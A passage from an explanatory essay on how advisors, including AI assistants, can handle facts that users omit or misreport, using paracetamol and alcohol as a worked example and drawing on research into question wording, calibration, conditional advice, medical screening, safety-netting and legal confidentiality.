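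For alcohol, the advisor might ask: "Alcohol can affect how safe paracetamol is for your liver. How many drinks do you have on a typical day: none, 1 or 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 9, or 10 or more?" The explanation helps users who didn't know that alcohol was relevant. Asking for a number means users don't have to call themselves heavy drinkers, and the higher options make four drinks look less extreme. The question doesn't reveal that the advice changes at three drinks, so a user who wants approval can't tell which answer will get it.

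For other medicines, a good question is "What else have you taken in the past 24 hours for pain, a cold or flu?" It presumes something common and fairly harmless, so it is unlikely to offend. Mentioning colds and flu may also remind users of a remedy they don't think of as medicine.

Questions about symptoms should begin more openly, for example with "Have you noticed anything else since the back pain started?" This wording doesn't suggest any particular symptom. General questions work badly when people want to hide something, but most users have little reason to hide a symptom. If a particular symptom such as fever would change the advice, the advisor can then ask "Have you had a fever, or not?", which makes it as easy to say no as yes.

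## How confident should advice be when facts remain unknown, and when should it be conditional?

Even after asking good questions, an advisor will be missing some facts, because some users don't answer, some answer falsely, and some subjects never come up. The advisor then has to decide how confident to sound, and whether to give one recommendation or several, each with its own condition.

### Two kinds of confidence

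Suppose an advisor wants to tell the user with back pain how sure it is that the full dose is safe. It could give its confidence on the assumption that the user's account is complete. Or it could give its overall confidence, which allows for the chance that the user drinks heavily and hasn't mentioned it. The law of total probability gives the overall figure as a weighted average:

overall confidence = P(account is complete) × confidence if it is complete + P(hidden fact) × confidence if the hidden fact is true

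Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full dose is 99% likely to be safe for someone who doesn't drink heavily and 60% likely to be safe for someone who does. The 1% risk for the first group comes from rare reactions that could also occur under cautious advice, which is why the earlier table of losses could leave it out. If 10% of users drink heavily, the overall confidence that the full dose is safe is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or 95.1%.

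The user wants to know whether the dose is safe for them, so a recommendation without conditions should come with the overall figure. An advisor that told 1,000 of these users "99%" would expect to be wrong about 10 of them, but it would be wrong about 49, 40 of them heavy drinkers. The 99% is accurate for people whose accounts are complete, but the user can't see that it assumes theirs is. Learning more medicine would barely help, because even eliminating the 1% risk would raise the advisor's overall confidence only to 96%.

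The overall figure of 95.1% doesn't describe any particular user. For a user who knows how much they drink, the right figure is either 99% or 60%, and the advisor can give both and explain which applies to whom. The overall figure is most useful to someone who has never counted their drinks, and to an advisor that has to choose a single recommendation for everyone.

### When nobody knows how common the fact is

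The 10% is the least certain number in this calculation. An advisor that knew nothing about how many users drink heavily could say only that its overall confidence was between 60% (if they all do) and 99% (if none do). Partial knowledge narrows the range. In the earlier example of a user who sends a full history but skips alcohol, the probability of heavy drinking is between 10% and 27% under rough assumptions about people's habits, so the overall confidence is between 88% and 95%.

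The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning for surveys with missing answers. His method calculates the result twice, giving every missing answer its lowest possible value and then its highest, instead of assuming, as researchers often do, that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Suppose a developer later asks 1,000 users who had questions about paracetamol whether they drink heavily. Of these, 800 answer truthfully, and 40 say they do. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 who don't answer could be heavy drinkers, so the share among all 1,000 is between 4% and 24%. A larger survey wouldn't narrow that range unless a larger proportion of people replied.

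A wide range matters only if the best advice changes somewhere within it. The tipping point is the probability of the hidden fact at which that happens:

tipping point = cost of needless caution ÷ (cost of needless caution + cost of harm)

In the painkiller example, the tipping point is 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%. The full dose is the better recommendation below that figure, and caution is better above it. The developer's range of 4% to 24% includes the tipping point, so the survey alone can't show which recommendation is better. But under the modest assumption that people who ignored the question are at least as likely to drink heavily as people who answered it, the range narrows to between 5% and 24%, and caution is better throughout.

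High confidence that something is safe isn't always enough to justify recommending it. At the tipping point, the advisor is still about 97% confident that the full dose is safe, but it should switch to caution if the probability of heavy drinking goes any higher, because wrongly recommending the full dose is 20 times as bad as wrongly advising caution.

An advisor can also be more confident in its conclusion the further the probability is from the tipping point. When 40% of heavy drinkers deny it, a user who says no has a 4.3% chance of being one, just below the 4.8% tipping point. Caution would become the better advice if slightly more than 11% of users drank heavily instead of 10%, or if the harm counted as 113 instead of 100, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely. With the improved wording, only 10% of heavy drinkers deny it, so a user who says no has a 1.1% chance of being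 one. The full dose then remains the better advice unless more than a third of users drink heavily.

### Do models lower their confidence when facts are missing?

The evidence is mixed, partly because some tests don't remove any facts. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings to 500 multiple-choice medical questions. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average stated confidence was 0.81 with no warning and 0.80 with the strongest one, and the other four models' averages hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as a failure to take uncertainty into account. But the questions were as complete as before, and GPT-5 still answered 82% to 84% of them correctly, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

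In a second test, the researchers deleted the correct answer from the list and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, though GPT-5's average confidence fell to 0.69. This test doesn't quite match the situation of an advisor with an incomplete account either, because only the correct option was missing and the question still contained everything the model needed to work out the answer.

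In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, read 45 invented cases and judged whether each patient's memory problems more likely came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Some cases lacked useful information, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. The model's average confidence was about 81% when the information was clear and 71% when some was missing.

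The model handled contradictory evidence less well. When the evidence moderately favoured an Alzheimer-type disorder but some of it pointed to depression, the model was right 44% of the time, yet its confidence was 73%. There were only nine such trials, but they suggest that a misstatement that conflicts with the rest of an account could cause more overconfidence than missing information.

### Letting the user apply the condition

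An advisor that can't find out whether a user drinks heavily can give advice for both cases: "If you have three or more drinks a day, don't take the full dose, and ask a pharmacist what is safe for you. If you have fewer, the full dose is fine for the two weeks your doctor approved."

The user can follow this advice without disclosing anything. That removes most of the reasons people give for withholding facts, since no one will lecture them and nothing goes into a record. The advice also helps people who didn't know that alcohol was relevant, and they don't have to answer a question first.

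Conditional advice works only if people follow the part that applies to them. Suppose 70% of heavy drinkers do so and the other 30% take the full dose anyway, while everyone else follows their part correctly. Among 1,000 users, 30 heavy drinkers then take the full dose, for an average loss of 3.0. The table compares this with the other options, both for ordinary users and for those who sent a full history but skipped alcohol:

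| Average loss per user | 10% drink heavily | 25% drink heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose for everyone | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Caution for everyone | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Badly worded question (40% of heavy drinkers deny it) | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Conditional advice (70% of heavy drinkers follow it) | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Well-worded question (10% of heavy drinkers deny it) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

For ordinary users, conditional advice works better than asking a badly worded question, but not better than asking a well-worded one. For the more suspicious group, it is twice as bad as advising caution, because more of these users are heavy drinkers who might ignore the condition. Conditional advice beats caution if more than 55% of heavy drinkers follow it among ordinary users, or more than 85% in the more suspicious group. An advisor should therefore rely less on users to apply the condition themselves when the hidden fact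 is more likely.

An advisor can also ask the question and still make its advice conditional. After a user says they don't drink heavily, it can recommend the full dose and repeat that this applies only below three drinks a day. A user who lied can then heed that limit without admitting the lie. If half of the users who falsely denied heavy drinking do so, the average loss falls from 4.0 to 2.0 for the badly worded question and from 1.0 to 0.5 for the well-worded one.

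The question should usually come before the condition, because conditional advice has to reveal the threshold that a good question keeps back.

A shorter form of conditional advice only states the assumption, as in "This assumes that you have fewer than three drinks a day." Lawyers do this routinely in written opinions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a 2026 study of AI research agents, counts such replies separately from those that ask a question and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. Stating the assumption is much better than hiding it, but it doesn't tell a heavy drinker what to do instead. Conditions can also concern things that haven't happened yet, as when a doctor tells a patient to come back if they develop a fever.

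### Conditions and hedges

Conditional advice names something the user can check and makes what they should do depend on the result. In "The full dose is generally fine, but be careful with alcohol," the warning is only a hedge. It makes the advice sound less certain without specifying how much alcohol matters or what being careful involves, so a heavy drinker and someone who never drinks get the same instruction.

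Models often express uncertainty but still commit to one interpretation. In *What Did They Mean?* (April 2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 questions about ambiguous social situations. In one, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, but nothing explicit had happened. The questions didn't contain enough evidence to establish what the other person meant. Of the 72 responses, 63 used words such as "maybe" and "possibly" but still organised the answer around one interpretation. The other 9 preserved the uncertainty.

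The models also gave advice that depended on an unverified interpretation in 63 responses. Claude did so less often (16 of 24 responses) than GPT (23) or Gemini (all 24), but it was the most likely to present a single conclusion in cautious wording. A reader might therefore find Claude the most careful of the three even when its answer gives no more consideration to other interpretations.

The study may have undercounted responses that preserved uncertainty because its standard was strict. A response failed if it recommended anything that presupposed one reading of the situation. One user asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject, and Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The researchers counted this as settling the question prematurely, but a gentle conversation could be sensible in either case. When the same action is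 best under every interpretation, an advisor can recommend it without choosing between them. The study has two other limitations. One author did the coding, and newer models may behave differently because the responses date from March 2025.

The researchers suggest separating what the user has reported from what the model infers. For the painkiller question, an advisor might write, "You've told me your doctor approved two weeks. I don't know how much you drink." This is more informative than adding "probably" to the recommendation because it identifies the missing fact.

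### Do people follow the right branch?

The closest thing to a large body of evidence on this question comes from nonprescription drug labels, which are mostly conditional advice. They list who should and shouldn't take the drug, and the buyer decides alone. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews nearly 20 years of research on these labels. People generally understand single statements. In a study of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug that a company wanted to sell without a prescription, over 90% of participants correctly answered questions about what the drug treated, how much to take and how often.

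People did far worse when they had to apply all the conditions to themselves. Of 209 people who believed they could start lovastatin immediately, only 3 met every criterion on the label. The criteria covered age, cholesterol level, risk factors, medical history, pregnancy and other medicines. With a list that long, some people will inevitably make a mistake. If people applied each of six conditions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, only 53% would get all six right.

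The lovastatin result was much worse than that, but the 209 don't include anyone who read the label, saw that the drug wasn't suitable and decided against it. A finding that 54% of people who bought a certain class of heartburn drugs didn't meet the criteria on the package leaves out the same group. These figures give the share of takers who shouldn't have taken the drug, while the 70% in the painkiller example is the share of people with the hidden fact who act on it correctly, so the label studies can't confirm or refute it. Results also vary a good deal between drugs. In a study of omeprazole, another heartburn drug, 19% of participants failed at least one of the six criteria.

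Some people don't read the conditions. In one survey, only 42% said they read everything on the label when taking a non-prescription medicine for the first time. Others read the conditions but don't follow them. Catlin and Brass describe people who believe they can choose their own dose regardless of the instructions and are more likely to exceed the limits. In a study of the same class of heartburn drugs, 68% said the label had little or no influence on their decision. A chat reply is shorter than a label and answers a question the user has just asked, but a user who wants permission to take the full dose can still easily read only the sentence that gives it.

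More explicit conditions seem to help. In a test of alcohol warnings on acetaminophen packages, people best remembered one in red print that detailed the danger of combining the two. This result is about memory and doesn't show that anyone drank less or took fewer tablets.

People may also misjudge which branch of conditional advice applies because they can't observe the fact it depends on. Bean and colleagues found that models suggested an average of 2.21 possible illnesses per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A patient can count last week's drinks but can't tell by looking whether a sore leg is a strained muscle or a blood clot. Advice that begins "if it's a blood clot" doesn't help them, whereas "if one calf is swollen"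 gives them something to check.

### Having the advisor choose the branch

The US regulator has concluded that labels aren't adequate for every drug. FDA's rule *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (December 2024) lets companies apply to sell some drugs without a prescription if they add a further check, such as a questionnaire to determine whether the drug is right for the buyer. A questionnaire combines the conditions for buyers, but they lose the privacy of reading a label, and the result depends on truthful answers.

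A small experiment suggests that people can decide faster and more accurately when someone else does that work. In *Personalized labeling*, Liu, Becker and colleagues (2026) had 72 people decide whether various medicines were suitable for hypothetical patients. Half of the labels came with a green tick or a red stop sign, supposedly from a phone app that knew the patient's health history. Participants who knew how the app worked were right 97.7% of the time with the symbols and 93.3% without them, and the symbols cut their decision time from 19 seconds to 10. The symbols made no significant difference for participants who didn't know what they meant.

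The symbols in this experiment were always correct. An app that didn't know about a patient's drinking would show the same green tick as one that did, and people who trusted it would have less reason to read the alcohol warning. A personal verdict is only as reliable as the facts it uses, so it suits cases where the advisor has good records or reliable answers. When an important fact is still in doubt, the advisor should show the condition beside its verdict.

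### How benchmarks score conditional answers

Several benchmarks test whether models can write conditional answers. An early one, *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), contains questions about long documents in which some answers hold only under certain conditions. Models of the time had particular difficulty selecting the right conditions. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 ambiguous questions, such as who was king of England in 1688. The answer is James II or William III, depending on whether the user means before or after the Glorious Revolution. Models that identified the conditions before answering performed 20% better, and giving them the conditions added another 5%.

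Training can help models cover more possibilities. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. For example, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could mean that the budget applies to both genres or only to thrillers. They rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for avoiding unnecessary ones when it wasn't. On ambiguous database requests like the one about films, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the same model given instructions but not this training.

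Training didn't stop the model from giving several answers to unambiguous questions. When a question about a passage had only one correct answer, the trained model usually included it, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 40.6% before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, offering too many plausible interpretations is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable if readers can quickly dismiss the extra ones. Three annotators judged that about nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers given with them, but the study didn't test whether someone with a real question could find the interpretation they meant.

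*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, compares conditional answers with other kinds of reply. It calls conditional answers "hedges", but it defines a hedge as many answers that depend on uncertain factors, which is closer to what this section calls conditional advice. GPT-4 recommended films to simulated users who had up to four requirements but didn't always mention them all. Conditional replies scored lower than direct ones. Replies that asked up to three questions scored nothing at first but did much better on the next turn, especially when the original request was very vague.

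However, the score was an average over every film in the reply, including those meant for people with different tastes. A user who hates musicals can easily skip that part of the list. Averaging over the whole list therefore amounts to assuming that readers can't tell which branch applies to them, which is too pessimistic for films but may be about right for a list of diagnoses. The simulated users also always answered questions truthfully, which biases the results in favour of asking.

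These benchmarks mostly concern ambiguous wording or facts in documents. They score whether a model writes the right conditional advice, but a heavy drinker benefits only if they recognise which condition applies to them and follow the advice for it. Measuring that benefit would require real people to whom the hidden fact applies, and a record of what they did after reading the advice.

### Writing conditions that people can use

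Each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible cases, so four facts produce 16, too many to cover separately in an answer about paracetamol. But those cases may lead to only two recommendations, so the advisor can group them by what the user should do and leave out facts that don't change the recommendation.

If the list of conditions is still long, or the user would have trouble working out which one applies, the advisor should ask about the facts most likely to matter and make its advice conditional only on what remains unknown. If it can neither ask nor give conditional advice, and one of the possible cases is dangerous, cautious advice for everyone may be best, as it was for the users who had sent a full history.

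The order matters too. Some people stop reading when they reach the answer they wanted, so the advisor should put the condition that makes the full dose unsafe before the permission to take it. It should also describe the condition in terms of behaviour, because many people who have four drinks a day don't think of themselves as heavy drinkers. For the painkiller question, a final reply might be:

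"Don't take the full dose if you have three or more alcoholic drinks a day (a large glass of wine can count as nearly two), or if you're taking anything else that contains paracetamol, such as some cold remedies. Ask a pharmacist what is safe for you. If neither applies, the full dose is fine for the two weeks your doctor approved."

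## How do doctors guard against what patients leave out?

Besides wording their questions well, doctors use different methods during medical intake, the first structured interview with a patient, to fill gaps that have different causes. A standard list of questions helps when the doctor wouldn't have thought to ask. A test helps when the patient doesn't know the answer or won't give it.

### The same questions for everyone

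A doctor who asks about alcohol only when something seems wrong will miss most of the patients who drink too much. *Clinician Suspicion of an Alcohol Problem* (Vinson, Turner and colleagues, 2013) compared the suspicions of 94 primary care clinicians with anonymous questionnaires that 1,699 of their patients filled in after a visit. The clinicians suspected a problem in only 27% of the patients whose answers indicated one, and in about 2% of the others.

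Most of the alcohol questions came from AUDIT-C, a widely used screening test. Its three questions cover how often the patient drinks, how many drinks they have on a typical drinking day, and how often they have six or more on one occasion. Each answer is scored from 0 to 4. Many clinics treat a total of at least 3 for women or 4 for men as positive, though Vinson and colleagues used 5 for everyone.

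The sensitivity of a test is the share of people with the problem whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the problem whom it clears. *Psychometric properties of measures of substance use* combines 45 results for AUDIT-C and arrives at a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 84%, with large differences between studies. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an alcohol problem, those figures imply roughly this:

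| | Patients with a problem who are flagged (of 100) | Other patients who are flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's suspicion | 27 | 18 |
| AUDIT-C | 87 | 144 |

Screening everyone finds 60 more patients with a problem, but only 38% of the people it flags have one. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask more questions, and a doctor who treats it as a diagnosis will usually be wrong. The sensitivity is probably overstated too, because researchers usually check a questionnaire against a longer interview, and a patient who hides their drinking from both counts as a correct negative.

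The total score can also hide the fact an advisor needs. Murnane, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Phosphatidylethanol Cutoffs for Self‐Reported Unhealthy Alcohol Use* that a score of 4 can mean one or two drinks on four or more days a week. Someone who has three drinks every day, the threshold in the painkiller example, but never has six on one occasion would score only 5. According to *Inconsistencies between alcohol screening results based on AUDIT-C scores and reported drinking*, some people also screen negative despite reporting heavy drinking sessions. Anyone deciding about a painkiller should look at the individual answers.

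### What happens when screening becomes routine

Patients can give inaccurate answers even to good questions in a busy clinic. *2012 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* (Rastegar, Kunins and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 6,861 patients at US veterans' clinics who answered the AUDIT-C alcohol questionnaire at a visit and again by post within 90 days. Of the 765 who screened positive by post, 61% had screened negative in the clinic.

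It seems likely that many of these patients gave lower answers face to face. The totals imply that about 467 patients were positive only by post and about 92 only in the clinic. Some of the 467 may have been drinking more by the time they filled in the postal form, but if changes in drinking explained all the mismatches, the two numbers should be roughly equal. Mismatches were more common among African-American patients than among white patients, so a doctor who relied on the clinic result would have been misinformed about some groups more often than others.

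For *Drinking pattern is more strongly associated with under-reporting of alcohol consumption*, Boniface, Kneale and Shelton (2014) interviewed ten people in London who had kept a drinking diary and answered an interviewer's questions. Six said they were more honest in the diary because it was anonymous. One said they became "a little bit defensive and a little bit glossy" when asked about drinking.

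Asking patients the same question at every visit doesn't necessarily lead them to disclose more. *Impact of system-level changes and training on alcohol screening and brief intervention* reports that when nurses at a family medicine clinic asked one alcohol question at every visit, the share of patients they asked fell from 71% to 45% over six months, and the share of answers that were positive fell from 22% to 14%. The nurses may have become more perfunctory, or patients may have learned which answer ended the conversation. Both groups disliked the routine. An annual written form still reached 85% of patients after six months, and 14% of those screens were positive.

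Screening also takes time that doctors may want to spend on something else. Vinson and colleagues mention a Danish trial after which the doctors stopped screening, partly because they thought patients saw it as a distraction from the reason for their visit. Many patients are never asked about alcohol. In one American survey, 49% of people aged 18 to 39 who had seen a doctor in the past year remembered being asked. *Alcohol Screening During US Primary Care Visits, 2014–2016* found documented screening in under 3% of visits, though a patient screened once a year would have many other visits without it.

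A doctor who asks about alcohol only when a patient looks like a drinker will miss cases, and the patients who are asked can tell what the doctor thinks of them. If the doctor asks everyone, they can truthfully say so, and patients have less reason to take offence.

### Should doctors double what patients report?

Levy and colleagues mention a conventional belief that doctors should double the drinking a patient reports and halve the exercise. They treat it as folklore and cite no study that tested it. A doctor writing in The Hospitalist calls doubling "standard wisdom" and suggests that tripling may be better. Refinery29 reported on a life insurer's poll of 200 doctors, some of whom said they doubled the units of alcohol patients reported.

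Sales figures seem to support the rule. Boniface and colleagues note that people in Great Britain reported drinking an average of 11.5 units a week in 2010, while UK sales came to 20.4 units per adult. Multiplying the reported figure by 1.8 would close that gap. The multiplier would be about 3.6 in Spain, where surveys captured only 28% of consumption in 2011, according to *Estimating average alcohol consumption in the population using multiple sources*. *Validation of survey information on smoking and alcohol consumption against import statistics* puts it at 2.3 to 2.5 in Greenland.

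However, surveys tend to miss some of the heaviest drinkers, including people who are homeless or live in hostels, so doubling a patient's answer to match sales partly attributes those people's drinking to the patient. The multipliers also describe whole populations. *Statistical modeling of volume of alcohol exposure for epidemiological studies* applies one factor to every age, sex and ethnic group, but presents this as an assumption, because the research on who under-reports most was inconclusive.

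The gap is much smaller when researchers compare two reports from the same person. Boniface and colleagues compared interviews with 3,774 English drinkers to diaries the drinkers kept for the following week. The diaries averaged 16.8 units and the interviews 16.1, a difference of about 4%. People whose diaries exceeded the recommended weekly limit recorded 5.3 units more than they had told the interviewer, while the rest recorded 1.6 fewer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that heavy drinkers under-report more, because some of the difference would appear even if everyone were accurate. The researchers sorted people by their diary week, so anyone who happened to drink more than usual that week was more likely to land in the heavier group. A Canadian study they cite found the opposite pattern, with low-risk drinkers underestimating more. Comparing interviews with diaries also can't detect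 drinking that someone hides in both.

A blood test can. Phosphatidylethanol, or PEth, forms in the blood only when a person has consumed alcohol, and it remains detectable for roughly two to four weeks. Vandenbroucke, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2026), in *Reference values for the alcohol biomarker phosphatidylethanol (PEth) in the Belgian population*, measured it in 487 adults who had also answered AUDIT-C. The two agreed for 78% of men and 83% of women. Among men, 13% had a higher blood result than their answers suggested and 9% a lower one. Among women it was 7% and 10%, so for them the mismatches ran slightly more often in the direction opposite to the one doctors expect. (AUDIT-C asks about the past year and PEth reflects the past few weeks, so a mismatch needn't mean that anybody misreported.)

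Under-reporting looks different among patients with more at stake. The figures below come from Rady and Cotter (2025), in *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease*, from *The global burden of metabolic and alcohol-associated liver disease (MetALD)*, and from the trial *Oral vs Extended-Release Injectable Naltrexone for Hospitalized Patients With Alcohol Use Disorder*. The studies defined under-reporting differently, so only large differences between their figures tell us much.

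| Group | Share who seemed to under-report |
|---|---|
| Danes at risk of liver disease for metabolic reasons, such as obesity | 11% |
| Overweight Americans with fatty liver disease | 16% |
| Trial patients with alcohol use disorder, three months on | 22% |
| Danes at risk of liver disease because of alcohol | 40% |
| American patients with chronic liver disease | 58% |

PEth is imperfect too. In *Identification of Alcohol Use Prior to Major Cancer Surgery*, PEth detected only 56% of the drinkers, though it never flagged a non-drinker. When Murnane and colleagues pooled 22 studies, the PEth level that best matched self-reported unhealthy drinking was 14 nanograms per millilitre in the US and about 66 in Africa. People in the two places may process alcohol differently or report their drinking differently, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

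A single multiplier for reported drinking can't fit both a group in which 11% under-report and one in which 58% do. In an invented example, 100 patients say they have two drinks a day, but only 75 are telling the truth and the other 25 have ten. The true average is four, so doubling the reported figure gives the right average but the wrong number for every patient. It overestimates the 75 truthful patients by two drinks and underestimates the other 25 by six.

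Doubling the reported amount also doesn't help when patients deny drinking, because the result is still zero. In *Comparison of Self-Reported Alcohol Consumption to Phosphatidylethanol Measurement among HIV-Infected Patients* (Bajunirwe, Haberer and colleagues, 2014), 29 of 119 patients in Uganda who had reported no drinking tested positive for a blood marker of alcohol.

Doubling the reported figure creates a further problem if the doctor then compares it with a recommended limit. Researchers have often worked out the health risks of drinking from people's own reports, which were presumably too low as well. The Greenland study argues that the resulting limits are probably still valid for use with self-reported amounts. A doctor who doubles the report first is correcting for underreporting that the limit already allows for.

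A better reason for caution with the 100 patients is that a quarter of them drink heavily, far above the tipping point of 4.8% in the painkiller example. Caution is therefore the best advice for all of them, and the doctor can give it without concluding that any particular patient has lied or writing "four drinks a day" in the records of the 75 patients who answered truthfully. If only 3 of the 100 were under-reporting, the full dose would be the better advice, but a doctor who doubled every answer would still withhold it.

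### Checking against something else

For medicines, the usual check is medication reconciliation, in which a doctor, nurse or pharmacist compares the patient's list with the packets the patient has brought in or with pharmacy records. This mostly catches medicines that patients forget or don't think of as medicines, such as an inhaler or a contraceptive pill. Neither source is complete. A pharmacy record shows what the patient collected, which they may not have taken, and it usually leaves out painkillers bought at a supermarket.

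Teenagers often hold back because a parent is in the room. Doctors commonly see them alone for part of the appointment, and explain beforehand what they will keep private and what they would have to pass on, such as a serious risk to life. Stating the exceptions may lead some teenagers to disclose less, but a teenager who discovers them afterwards is unlikely to confide in a doctor again. Adults worry about privacy too. Levy and colleagues cite a national survey in which 12.3% of patients had at some time withheld information because they were concerned about the privacy or security of their records.

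Relatives can supply facts that the patient can't, such as how long a seizure lasted or whether the patient has become more forgetful. But relatives see only part of the patient's life and may have their own reasons for describing it in a certain way. One American study that Rady and Cotter describe combined patients' own accounts with other people's to judge the accuracy of PEth, a blood test for alcohol use, in 213 liver transplant recipients. Of those who tested positive, 29% denied drinking. These patients have unusually strong reasons to deny it. *Alcohol Relapse After Liver Transplantation* lists fear of being refused a transplant among the reasons that questionnaires may miss alcohol problems.

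Doctors can use patients' answers to decide whom to test. In the Danish study, using AUDIT-C to choose who needed a PEth test would have cut the number of tests by 43% while missing only about 3% of people with high PEth levels.

Doctors sometimes run a test regardless of what the patient tells them. *Detection of unrecognized pregnancy prior to a fluoroscopy‐guided interventional procedure* describes one hospital's policy for pain treatments guided by X-ray. Staff ask women of childbearing age about pregnancy by phone a few days beforehand and again on arrival. If a woman says no both times, they still do a urine test. According to *A Clinical Audit of Pregnancy Testing in Females Presenting With Abdominal Pain*, the Royal College of Surgeons of England calls for a pregnancy test for every female patient of childbearing age who comes to a surgical department with acute abdominal pain. One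 possible cause of such pain is an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can be fatal.

A woman can sincerely say she isn't pregnant because she doesn't know she is, and rewording the question won't change her answer. Testing everybody therefore doesn't presume that patients lie. *Pregnancy screening practices and treatment of pregnant patients among radiation oncologists* cites rates of unrecognised pregnancy before surgery from 0.3% to 2.2%, so testing 1,000 such patients would find between 3 and 22 pregnancies. Testing can be worthwhile when the test is cheap and the possible harm is severe. Testing everybody also spares staff from deciding whose denial to doubt.

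Pregnancy testing has limits. *Pregnancy Screening before Diagnostic Radiography in Emergency Department* warns that a negative result doesn't replace questions about the patient's periods, since a test can miss a very early pregnancy. *Rupture of an unsuspected ectopic pregnancy following a hysterosalpingography* describes a pregnancy that doctors missed before an X-ray examination of the womb, but still finds too little evidence to recommend testing everyone before that procedure. It favors scheduling the procedure early in the menstrual cycle and testing women whose cycles or histories are unreliable. Staff also may not test consistently. In *Pregnancy testing in patients undergoing radiation therapy*, only 16 of 95 patients who might have been pregnant had a test within the two weeks before treatment began.

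### Advice on when to come back

No intake catches everything, so doctors also tell patients what should bring them back. In Britain this is called safety-netting. Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019), in *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, define the advice as information that helps patients recognise when to seek further help because their condition has changed or not improved, or because they are worried. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* distinguishes it from follow-up. "Come back in two weeks" is follow-up, while "come back if you get a fever" is safety-netting because it is conditional.

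Unlike a question, safety-netting doesn't require the doctor to know which fact is missing. A doctor might tell a patient with what seems to be a pulled muscle to seek help if their calf swells. That advice applies even if the patient never mentioned a recent long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely.

Safety-netting advice is especially useful when the doctor can't examine the patient, but doctors don't always give it even then. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, doctors gave it in 58 of 96 calls but for only 43% of problems, so patients who raised several problems often got it for some and not others. In five of the calls without it, the doctor had arranged to see the patient that day.

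How well safety-netting works is less clear. Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues call it best practice in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (2022), but say doctors lack evidence-based guidance on how to word it. In *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, 26 patients and clinicians in Sweden suggested methods such as asking patients to explain the advice in their own words and making it easy to return. These proposals are sensible, but the study didn't test whether they change what patients do.

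Safety-netting is also a poor substitute for asking a question when warning signs appear late. Liver damage from paracetamol, for example, may cause few symptoms at first. An advisor can tell the user to stop taking it and get urgent help if their skin or eyes turn yellow, but it should still ask about alcohol before the user takes the first tablet.

### What an AI assistant can copy

The standard questions are the easiest method for an AI assistant to adopt. It can ask everyone who wants to take paracetamol for two weeks about alcohol and other medicines, even when nothing in the message suggests a problem. This would help because models tend to answer too readily when a question sounds harmless. The assistant can also explain why it is asking and, if true, say that it asks everyone. If it remembers earlier conversations, it should occasionally confirm an old answer instead of repeating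 every question each time, because the nurses' practice of asking at every visit went so badly.

Safety-net advice needs no equipment, and users can reread it in a chat, unlike in a spoken consultation. Assistants can also do part of medication reconciliation by asking the user to copy the active ingredients from each packet or send a photo. This is more reliable than asking whether they take "anything else with paracetamol in it", because many people don't know what their cold remedy contains. For a possible pregnancy, the assistant can suggest a home test and explain what to do after either result.

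An assistant can't feel an abdomen or take blood, and it normally hears only from the user. It can't offer a teenager time alone if a parent is reading the screen. It usually can't book a follow-up appointment or phone a patient who doesn't return.

Access to medical records would fill some of these gaps. A blood result or a list of dispensed prescriptions gives the assistant evidence that doesn't depend on what the user chooses to type. But a note such as "drinks socially" probably records what the user once told a nurse. If the assistant counts that note and the user's denial as two independent pieces of evidence, it will be too confident that the user isn't a heavy drinker.

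## How do lawyers, tax advisers and insurers handle incomplete accounts?

Lawyers, tax advisers and insurers depend more than doctors do on what the client reports, because doctors can sometimes test what a patient tells them. Legal rules have therefore had to establish who must volunteer facts, who must ask for them, and who bears the loss if neither side does so.

### Confidentiality in exchange for candour

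A lawyer can't advise a client properly without knowing about anything illegal the client may have done, so the law gives clients some protection if they speak openly. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a model for state rules, prohibits lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, with some exceptions. According to an official comment, which the North Dakota Courts publish with their state's version, this encourages clients to be frank "even as to embarrassing or legally damaging subject matter".

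A lawyer's duty of confidentiality restricts what the lawyer may disclose. Attorney-client privilege also generally stops a court from forcing the lawyer or the client to reveal what they said to each other in order to obtain or give legal advice. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Company v. United States* (1981) that the privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients". The privilege covers the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, so a client can't hide a bank transfer by telling a lawyer about it.

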